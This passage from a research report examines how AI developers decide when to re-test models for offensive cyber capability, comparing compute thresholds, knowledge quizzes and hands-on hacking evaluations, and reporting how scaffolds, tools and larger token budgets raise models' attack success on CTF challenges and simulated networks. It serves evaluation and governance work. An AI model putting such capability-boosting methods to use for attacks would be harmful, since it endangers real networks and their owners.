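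More recently, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges built around real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top tier. A safety margin of 20 percentage points would have covered the change on the medium challenges, but not on the easy or hard ones. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also described a step rather than a trend, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

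### Gains that the increment does not count

A developer has to express a new scaffold or tool as an amount of compute to put U into the inequality. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It equals C′/C, where C is the model's training compute and C′ is the training compute that a model without the scaffold or tool would need to get the same score.

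One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold in which a model explores several lines of attack on a problem, tests its code and learns from failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold improved performance more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem, which shows that using more compute when a model runs can have a similar effect to using more in training.

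Most of the techniques in the survey were equivalent to using more than 5× the training compute, and many to more than 20×. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about 5× on general science benchmarks and more than 67× on mathematics. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900× when human raters judged how well it followed them, which was what the training had rewarded, but it brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had low confidence in each separate figure. Their data come from models of 2023 and earlier, and none of the estimates is for cyberattacks. The survey is useful today mainly as historical evidence that gains after pretraining could be large and require little compute. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a developer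 counting only raw operations would have recorded about 1.01× and not repeated the tests.

Suppose a developer has a 4× increment and a 6× margin. Since the last full test, its model has gained 3× in effective compute and a new scaffold worth 5×. The combined gain is 15×, two and a half times the margin, but no new test is triggered because only the 3× counts towards the increment.

Multiplying the two may overstate the total. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task. They also noted that larger models often benefit more from a given technique, which would raise the total. Even a large error in either direction would not change the result in this example, as long as the scaffold is worth more than 2×, which is enough for the model to pass the 6× margin.

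In hands-on cyber tests, a language model without a scaffold cannot run commands on the target machine, so no amount of extra training would let the bare model complete the task, and C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing two scaffolds with each other instead. "Worth 5×" must then mean 5× relative to the scaffold in the last full test, and the developer has to keep that old scaffold working to measure it.

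### Can one multiplier describe progress?

Effective compute has a similar weakness because it reduces every improvement in algorithms and data to a single factor. A single factor works if an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale and for every skill.

Research since 2025 gives reasons to doubt that it does. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the individual innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. They accounted for a factor of about 6,930 only after allowing gains to vary with scale. Most of that came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size.

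Davidson and colleagues pointed out that a developer could define the gain as how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, or as how much less the new method needs to match the old. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at all scales.

A general efficiency factor also wouldn't show that some skills improve more than others. Astra's success rate, for example, more than quadrupled on one tier of Irregular's challenges and doubled on another. A developer could calculate a separate multiplier for cyber, but only from cyber test results, so it would be a capability delta expressed in different units.

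### When the test itself reads too low

The remaining factor in the inequality, E, concerns the quality of the last test. The formal model by Bova and colleagues, whose formula for missed crossings appears in the first section, shows how a shortfall arises even when testers do nothing obviously wrong. It rests on four assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and testers can put their tests in order along it.
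- At each level of the scale, the tests have a certain sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they detect that a model has reached that level.
- Testers report the highest level that any test detects.
- A model never passes a test above its true level, so there are no false positives.

The reported level can then equal the true level or fall below it, so on average it is too low. Bova and colleagues define the bias as the expected estimate minus the true level. Their text calls this bias positive, but it is negative by their own formula. If r is constant and the true level is y, the average shortfall is (1 − exp(−ry))/r, which quickly approaches 1/r as y increases, so doubling the sensitivity of the tests roughly halves the shortfall.

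The same gap makes monitoring lag behind the model's capability. In one simulation, capability rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the danger threshold is 5. A sensitive set of tests detects that the model has crossed the threshold after half a step on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity never detects the crossing in just under 10% of cases, and takes 1.5 steps in the rest.

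The results get much worse when there are few tests for more serious dangers. Bova and colleagues modelled this by lowering the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6. The better set still missed the crossing only about 10% of the time, because of its strong coverage just past the threshold. The weaker set missed it 40% of the time. (With r = 0.5 from level 5 to level 6 and 0.1 from there to level 10, the exponent is 0.5 + 0.4, and exp(−0.9) is 0.41.) If the threshold lies beyond the point where coverage drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

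In the model, earlier results carry over, so repeating an unchanged set of tests gives new information only about levels that the AI system could not reach before. If the set contains no sensitive tests at those levels, testing every month is no better than testing every year. Long gaps are also a problem, because a large jump in capability between two tests can cause a large error all at once.

Cyber testers are close to running out of hard tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A developer with a similar suite could test a stronger successor the day it finished training and see no change. AISI is building harder tests, and Bova and colleagues recommend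 splitting a testing budget between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it.

Their model shows how errors behave but does not provide numbers a developer could use. They found it difficult to infer r from real evaluations and expect their assumptions to fail in practice. The assumption of a single capability scale looks especially doubtful for cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Irregular's easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. If an AI model's level determined which tests it could pass, one would expect its success rate to fall as the challenges got harder.

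### Compute as a first filter

Given these gaps, the case for using compute rests on its convenience. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as an initial filter for regulators deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Training compute correlates with capability, a developer knows it before training starts, and counting it costs very little. Outsiders can check the figure, and a company that cuts its compute to avoid the rules will usually have a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they would use model evaluations to determine which protections are appropriate for the models selected.

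Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to rely on fixed compute thresholds. Newer small models often outperform much larger old ones because of better data, better post-training and techniques applied when the model is run. A fixed threshold can therefore flag a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale.

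Both works are about fixed, industry-wide thresholds. A re-testing increment compares a model with an earlier one from the same developer, which removes some of the variation that Hooker describes. Using effective rather than raw compute removes more, because it also counts improvements in algorithms and data. But it loses much of what Heim and Koessler value in compute, because an auditor can check a count of operations, whereas an efficiency multiplier is the developer's own estimate. A developer in a hurry has a reason to choose a low multiplier, since that would delay the next test.

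Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers increasingly gain capability from inference compute, the computing a model uses when it runs. If users can get better performance by letting a model work for longer, training compute no longer determines what it can do. Developers can also use inference during training, for instance by having a model work at length on problems and then training a new version on the best results. Such gains could build up inside a company without a large new pretraining run to signal them.

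AISI's tests on simulated networks found improvements from both newer models and larger token budgets. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in its 32-step corporate attack rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and required no special skill from the user. This second improvement involved no training, so a retesting rule based on increases in training compute would miss it.

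*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) extends this criticism to scaffolds. It argues that restricting particular models gains less time than policymakers think, because the surrounding software contributes so much. It cites a case in which an automated search for better scaffolds greatly improved an open-weight model. It adds that state-backed groups and organised criminals do not lack good scaffolds, and that a scaffold becomes a commodity once someone publishes it. This gives developers a reason to run the full test with the strongest scaffold and largest token budget they can manage. Doing so brings U close to 1 on the day of the test, where it stays until somebody builds a better scaffold or pays for a larger budget.

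## Comparisons across many models: do compute, general ability or knowledge scores predict cyber performance?

A developer could skip many full cyber tests if a simpler measure rose and fell with hacking skill. The obvious candidates are training compute, a general ability score and a security knowledge quiz. Researchers have looked for such a measure by scoring many models on several measures and comparing the rankings. The rankings often match, because strong models tend to be strong at most things. But most of these studies measured differences as large as that between a toy model and a leading one, and a developer comparing January's version of a model with June's has to detect a far smaller difference.

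### What the quizzes contain

WMDP-Cyber is the cyber part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote the whole set at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge and leave out anything sensitive. The cyber part covers vulnerabilities and exploitation techniques, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) puts it at about 1,990 questions.

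CyberMetric is broader and more like a professional exam. GPT-3.5 drafted its 10,000 four-option questions from standards, books and research papers, and human experts spent over 200 hours checking them (*CyberMetric*, 2024). Shorter versions have 80, 500 and 2,000 questions.

CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the defender's work of interpreting reports about attackers. It has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) lists the benchmark's other tasks, which include matching a published vulnerability to its type of weakness, rating its severity and naming the group behind an incident.

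SecBench is the largest of the four, with 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions. Most come from a question-writing contest held in Chinese. *SecBench* (2024) reports that nearly 9,000 of the multiple-choice questions and 100 of the short-answer questions are in English.

Here is an invented question in the usual format. Why does a website add a random "salt" to each password before hashing it?

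- A. To make the password shorter
- B. To give two users with the same password different hashes
- C. To let staff recover forgotten passwords
- D. To speed up logins

The answer is B, and a student could know it without ever having seen a password database.

Models were already scoring near the maximum on CyberMetric in 2025. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave five models 4,500 CyberMetric questions. All five, including GPT-5 and the fairly small open model Qwen3-32B, scored between 87% and 89%. Scores were lower on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions (67% to 75%) and on SecEval, a similar quiz of about 2,000 questions (70% to 78%). Today's leading models are stronger, so they presumably have less room to improve on these two tests. The highest realistic score may also be below 100%, because models can get faulty questions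 right only by luck.

### Quiz scores beside hands-on results

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also gave some of the same models hands-on tests, including Cybench and a group of simulated networks known as cyber ranges. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text (the "flag"). Four models have scores on both the quizzes and Cybench.

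| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | CTIBench multiple choice | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 73% | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 75% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 67% | 10% | No result |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that security knowledge does not imply the ability to attack or defend. The drop from 89% to 31% is weak evidence for this, since a knowledge test can be much easier than a practical one and still rank the models correctly, and the ranking matters more for a trigger. GPT-5 came last of the four models on CyberMetric, but second on Cybench and first on the cyber ranges. The rank correlation with Cybench (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) works out at exactly zero for SecEval and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the other quizzes. Four models are far too few to establish a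 correlation, but these scores don't support the idea that the quizzes predict hacking performance.

The comparison between alias0 and alias1 comes closest to a re-testing decision. Both models come from Alias Robotics, the security company where the paper's authors work, and alias1 has stronger reasoning. From alias0 to alias1, the CyberMetric score rose by one point, SecEval fell by six and CTIBench's multiple-choice score fell by two, so a knowledge screen would not have triggered a re-test. Yet alias1 solved 11 of 35 Cybench challenges, up from 5 for alias0, and did clearly better on the cyber ranges. The six extra challenges could partly reflect luck, because each result came from a single attempt, and the company was testing its own products. This one case suggests that knowledge screens can miss capability gains, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

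In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied where models fail to use their technical knowledge. They collected 1,084 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a challenge, had GPT-4 extract the technical points, and turned these into 1,996 multiple-choice questions. They tested five models, the newest from 2024, on these questions, first with the answer options and then without them. The models scored 79% to 88% with the options and 30% to 52% without.

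Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If GPT-4o guessed among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, its 88% score with the options implies that it knew about 84% of the answers, but it got only 51% right without them. Removing the options also revealed differences between models. Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the options (86.5% against 85.9%) and 15 points lower without them. A developer could therefore make a screen more informative by removing the options, though a person or program would then have to grade free-text answers. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for this. When a second model re-graded GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, the score was three points higher.

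Solving a challenge is harder than answering questions about the subject. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 87.8% score on multiple-choice questions with its 19.5% success rate on actual challenges. Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier experiments and found that some agents lacked a software library and could not install it, while others wrote a complete script but failed to debug it. In one cryptography challenge, the agent had the knowledge that a quiz would test and correctly worked out that it had to factorise a large number, but it never looked the number up in an online database of known factors and ran out of time.

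Researchers have reported a similar gap in defensive work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on three stages of an analyst's job: sorting incoming reports, searching for further evidence and drafting an assessment. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the results refute the assumption that structured threat-intelligence tests predict open-ended work. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, but it suggests that CTIBench scores would be a poor guide even to performance on an analyst's work, which the test resembles most.

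Hands-on scores can also partly reflect recall, because solutions to old challenges are on the web. *CTFusion* (2026) ran an agent on the public NYU CTF Bench, then repeated the test with an instruction to rely on reasoning rather than memory of the challenge. Successes fell from 49 of 360 attempts to 35. Chance could explain part of the drop, and the instruction may have discouraged the agent from using some legitimate knowledge. If the effect is real, old public challenges overstate how closely knowledge and hacking skill are related, because memory raises scores on both knowledge and hands-on tests.

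### One factor behind most benchmarks

A general ability score is a more promising predictor than a knowledge test because it draws on many tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in the same way. The paper used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixes of scores along which the models differ most. One mix explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.

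Within each family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, a relationship that Ho and colleagues later used too. The line differs between families, so compute alone was a much poorer predictor than general ability. The same relationship can be used to calculate, from a model's general ability, how much compute a reference family would have needed to match it, much as in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

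Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve from general ability to scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The curve, fitted only to weaker models, accurately predicted GPT-4's scores. Programming ability counted heavily in the prediction. Neither collection tests hacking, but Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* mentions a consistent argument, that coding and cyber skill may be closely correlated and so coding tests may help assess cyber capability. If so, a coding benchmark would be a sensible part of a capability delta.

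*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figure for a cyber test. It compares WMDP-Cyber scores with a general-ability score for 26 chat models. The rank correlation was 0.86, and the correlation between WMDP-Cyber and training compute was also 0.86. (Both are negative in the paper, which reverses WMDP scores so that a higher score means less hazardous knowledge.) The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figure relates general ability to quiz scores rather than hacking performance. Still, it suggests that WMDP-Cyber largely measures general ability. A developer who adds such a quiz to a general capability delta therefore gets less than two independent alarms, because each is likely to miss changes that the other misses.

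Later work found the same broad pattern with newer models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). Studies disagree on the number of factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second dimension on which Anthropic's models stand out, while other studies have found one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to each study's choice of models and benchmarks. If general ability is whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common, a skill that few of them test will hardly affect it.

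### A forecast for Cybench

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used general ability to predict results on a hands-on cyber test. It first compared four predictors on 38 models and six general benchmarks. The typical error was 7 percentage points for a general factor like Ruan's, 8 for Elo (a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers), 10 for training compute and 15 for release date.

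They then forecast Cybench scores in two steps, predicting Elo from release date and the Cybench score from Elo. They expected 55% in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best public scaffolds, and they expected the best systems to reach 90% around December 2026. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, scored 89%, according to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety evaluations. The same page lists 100% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

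Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, so the comparison is not exact. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for models that reason at length before acting. Still, the forecast was more than 20 points too low, while the same method had typically been off by about 10 points on past data. We cannot tell from this result which step of the forecast failed. General ability may have grown faster than expected, or hacking ability may have grown faster than general ability. In the second case, a trigger based on the change in general capability would have prompted cyber tests too late.

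### Indices as capability deltas

A developer that wants to use general ability as a trigger needs one number that stays meaningful after individual benchmarks fill up. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index for this purpose, using the method of Ho and colleagues and nearly 40 benchmarks. The index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, and each benchmark gets its own curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

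Here c is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Once the curves are known, any subset of the benchmarks is enough to estimate a new model's ability.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic adopted a version of this approach, combining internal and external benchmarks into an index for its evaluation of Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi judged that the model fit the general trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had crossed an alarming threshold. The model was also well ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. A general index would dilute such a jump because it includes dozens of tests unrelated to hacking.

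A cyber index needs to include hard enough tests. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first because many of the benchmarks used to compare them had scores close to the maximum. Newer tests showed the gap, including ExploitBench, which has 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic found that every language model it tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage, building the components of a working attack. A smooth index hides this kind of jump, so a small rise in the total can include a new skill.

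### Why a correlation of 0.86 can still make a poor trigger

The first reason is the range of models. Ren and colleagues' chat models ran from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of 2024, and almost any test can put such a field in order. A developer compares versions that are much closer together. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation within a narrower group is

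r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the wide group and u is the narrow group's spread as a fraction of the wide one's. With r = 0.86 and a quarter of the spread, r′ is 0.39. With a tenth of the spread, it is 0.17. Ren and colleagues used ranks, for which the formula is only approximate, but the size of the drop would be similar.

Quiz scores also become less sensitive to gains in ability as they approach 100%. On the curve above, a small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to s(1 − s), where s is the current score. At 89%, the same gain raises the score about 40% as much as it did at 50%. At 97%, it raises the score only 12% as much. A developer can compensate by using a smaller rise to trigger repeat tests, but that rise soon becomes smaller than the noise.

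Scores also cluster on hands-on tests. In November 2026, the top nine models in Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests models on finding and patching security bugs, all scored between 74.6% and 80.4%. GPT-6 Luna was within two points of GPT-6 Sol at a tenth of the cost per test, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored slightly higher than the version of Opus 5.5 that Vals AI tested. Several of these models may differ a great deal in what they could do to a defended network, but this test would not show the difference.

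The third reason is that compute, quiz scores and hacking scores have all risen year after year, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. The number of research papers on AI would also predict hacking scores quite well. For the quiz to work as a trigger, versions of a model with unusual gains on the quiz must also have unusual gains in hacking. Testing this would take many versions of the same model, each scored on both. The closest case here is the pair of alias models, where the two scores did not change together.

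### Twenty versions of one model

Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model over a year, and five of them would count as dangerous on a full test. The developer runs a knowledge screen on all 20 and plans to run the full test on every version the screen flags.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cleared by the screen | 2 | 10 | 12 |
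| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The developer runs 8 full tests instead of 20, which saves 36 weeks of expert time at three weeks per test. Five of the eight are false alarms, and two dangerous versions do not get a full test.

Passing the screen is only mildly reassuring, because one in six of the 12 versions that pass is dangerous, compared with one in four of all 20 versions. If the developer had picked eight versions at random, it would have caught two dangerous ones on average, compared with the three caught by the screen. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a screen that flagged no versions would classify 15 of the 20 correctly, two more than this screen does, while missing every dangerous one.

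If quiz score and danger both follow a bell curve, a correlation of about 0.4 between them would produce roughly this table. The 0.86 correlation fell to about that level when the spread of models shrank to a quarter of its original size, so a quiz can look excellent in a published comparison and still produce results like those in the table when used inside a company.

The developer could lower the score that triggers a full test. If it had to flag 15 versions to catch all five dangerous ones, it would run seven more full tests to find two more dangerous versions, which is about ten weeks of expert work for each additional dangerous version. Many developers would accept that extra work for a model that could attack real networks, but the screen would then save only 5 tests out of 20.

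### Where a knowledge screen is useful

Published comparisons include models of widely varying ability, which makes a quiz look like a better predictor than it is, but a quiz that works across that range is useful for identifying weak models. A small model that scores close to 25% on four-option questions is guessing, and it is unlikely to plan an attack unless it can look up what it doesn't know. Developers release many small and distilled models, and a quiz can show that most of the weakest ones don't need a full test. A leading model will pass the quiz easily, so the result can't show whether a full test is unnecessary. Using any score, from a quiz or a hands-on test, means assuming that the model tried to do well.

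Quizzes are also cheap and easy to repeat. Two teams with the same questions and answer key should get nearly the same result, whereas scores on hands-on tests depend heavily on elicitation. Shorter quizzes give less precise scores. At a score of 88%, the 80-question version of CyberMetric has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, against 0.3 for the full 10,000 questions. Public questions can also leak into training data. AthenaBench, an extension of CTIBench, counters this by drawing new questions from live vulnerability databases, but its scores are then no longer exactly comparable with those from the previous version.

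Multiple-choice questions also work early in training. The pretrained version of the Llama-based security model was tested on only two of CTIBench's five parts, because most of the others require a model that reliably follows instructions. A developer could run such questions on a checkpoint weeks before any hands-on test would give a meaningful result.

The strongest argument for a knowledge screen is that it can detect the effect of specialist training data, which barely changes total training compute. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a model trained for security work, lists the data behind several earlier ones. One of them, PRIMUS, has 2.57 billion tokens of security text for pretraining. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that large models train on, but a security quiz covers this material, so the model's score should rise if it still has room to. The score should also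 fall if a developer filters such material out. A sudden rise would indicate that the model has learned more about security, and a hands-on test would then have to establish whether it can use that knowledge.

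## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change its scaffold, tools or token budget

Training on specialist data changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a security knowledge test can detect it. A new scaffold, an added tool or a larger token budget doesn't change the weights, so it can't trigger a retest through either a compute increment or a knowledge test, which testers normally run without tools. Several groups have kept a model fixed and measured how much such changes can affect its hands-on performance.

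The effects of scaffold, tools and token budget are hard to separate completely. A scaffold that summarises old notes lets a model use a bigger budget, and a tool that replaces twenty commands with one makes the same budget last longer. Only experiments that change one of the three at a time can show which one caused an improvement.

### Four scores on the same hacking challenges

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level, released in 2023. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original study. Google DeepMind then reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, which suggested that models were poor hackers. Later in 2024, a scaffold called EnIGMA, which gave models interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 81 of 85 with a much simpler design (*Hacking CTFs with Plain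 Agents*, 2024).

The four studies used different models and slightly different sets of challenges, so the rise from 29% to 95% reflects both better models and better scaffolds. Turtayev and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison by running one model, GPT-4o, under several conditions. With a scaffold like the original one (ten actions, with a memory of the last five), GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges in a single attempt and 43 when it had ten attempts. It solved 79 with the best design, which had it reason in writing before each action and make a plan partway through. That design also allowed 30 turns and five attempts, and supplied more preinstalled software. Letting a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan raised the total to 81.

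They then changed one part of the best agent at a time.

| Change to the best agent | What it alters | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 81 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | Budget | 77 |
| 10 seconds per command instead of 5 minutes | Budget | 78 |
| No extra software packages | Tools | 78 |
| No planning step | Scaffold | 78 |
| Original command format instead of structured output | Scaffold | 73 |
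| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o | Model | 71 |

No single part added more than eight solved challenges, although the whole package added at least 36 for GPT-4o. The table probably understates each part's effect, because the other parts can compensate when one is missing. Still, a developer that checked each improvement separately and ignored the small ones could have missed the whole gain. Changing the format in which the model issued its commands had almost as large an effect as switching to a much smaller model.

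Some solutions may have come from memory. An agent based on an older model occasionally submitted the answer to a different challenge, and when the agent was supposed to guess answers without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them on easy tasks. But memorised answers would inflate the scores in every condition, so they are not a good explanation for the rise from 43 to 79.

### What $36 of computing bought

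*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve an open model with little money and no outside help. The researchers put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct in an existing scaffold and split 90 solvable InterCode-CTF challenges into 54 for development and 36 for testing. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the model solved 58% of the test challenges on average. The attacker's budget was less than $36, enough for eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

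Four of the five methods left the model's weights unchanged. The next section covers the fifth, fine-tuning. In the other four, the attacker could allow more attempts, allow more rounds per attempt, have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, or have it redesign its workflow and keep the version that did best on the development challenges. Within the budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. Rewriting the instructions worked best, and it beat simply trying again while needing only one extra step per attempt. Extra rounds had diminishing returns, partly because the model kept repeating the same command. Redesigning the workflow also helped, but the search used a lot of compute for such a small budget.

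Part of the 40% comes from how Wei and colleagues scored the attempts. The baseline allows one attempt, while the improved figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had a probability p = 0.58 of success on every challenge, two attempts would give a success rate of 82%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so a second attempt adds less than this, though it can still help a lot. An attacker working on a copy of some software can retry as often as they like. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, which removes most of the gain from retrying.

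The experiment used a 2024 model and school-level challenges, so the 40% is weak evidence about today's models. The compute comparison is less dated. An H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that adds three parts in a million, far too little to trigger a retest under any compute increment.

### An added layer for attacks on networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, reports the largest gain from software around a fixed model. Incalmo is a layer between the model and the target network. The model chooses each step from five high-level tasks, and conventional programs carry out the details. Other services track what the attack has found and which routes remain open.

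The system compared with Incalmo gave the model a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The model captured at least one critical asset on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the command line. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, and the command line on none. A successful attack cost no more than $15.

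Singer and colleagues also tested how much each part of Incalmo contributed, using ten of the networks and ten models. When they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 detailed ones, no model succeeded on any network. When they kept the high-level tasks but removed access to the record-keeping services, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The high-level tasks therefore contributed more than the record-keeping services. The choice of model mattered less than either. With all of Incalmo in place, each model succeeded on six to nine networks, and small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it.

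This result matters to a developer even if it measures the toolkit rather than the model, because the code for combining the tools with a model is public and the developer wants to know what people can do with its model. Conventional tools were not enough by themselves, since an established attack program that uses no language model made little headway on the ten networks where the study tested it. However, the simulated networks had known weaknesses and no defenders, and Anthropic itself noted that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and that threatening real networks would require new ones.

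### Token budgets from 10 million to 100 million

Larger token budgets require no new software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that on "The Last Ones", its 32-step network attack, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps at the larger budget and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later recorded completions in 6 of 10 attempts for the newer checkpoint and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

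AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete takeovers. The test networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts, so the results do not show what a larger budget would achieve against a well-defended target.

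AISI has more data on shorter tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with five attempts per challenge and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. To see whether a model had stopped improving, they calculated its rate of improvement at the limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

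The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth counted as weak if g was below 1. All ten models were above that threshold at 50 million tokens, but it is low, so this means only that the curves had not flattened. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off at a high score, and Sonnet 4.5 at a low one.

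Larger token budgets help less in other subjects. Nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raised scores by 0.3 percentage points, and a far larger budget increase on a medical benchmark raised them by about the same amount. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In the hacking challenges, the models also received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded. This feedback makes larger budgets more useful, but real attackers usually know when they have got in too.

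When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. That sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The 14-hour figure is probably partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

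Progress also looks faster with larger token budgets. For models released in the year before the study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

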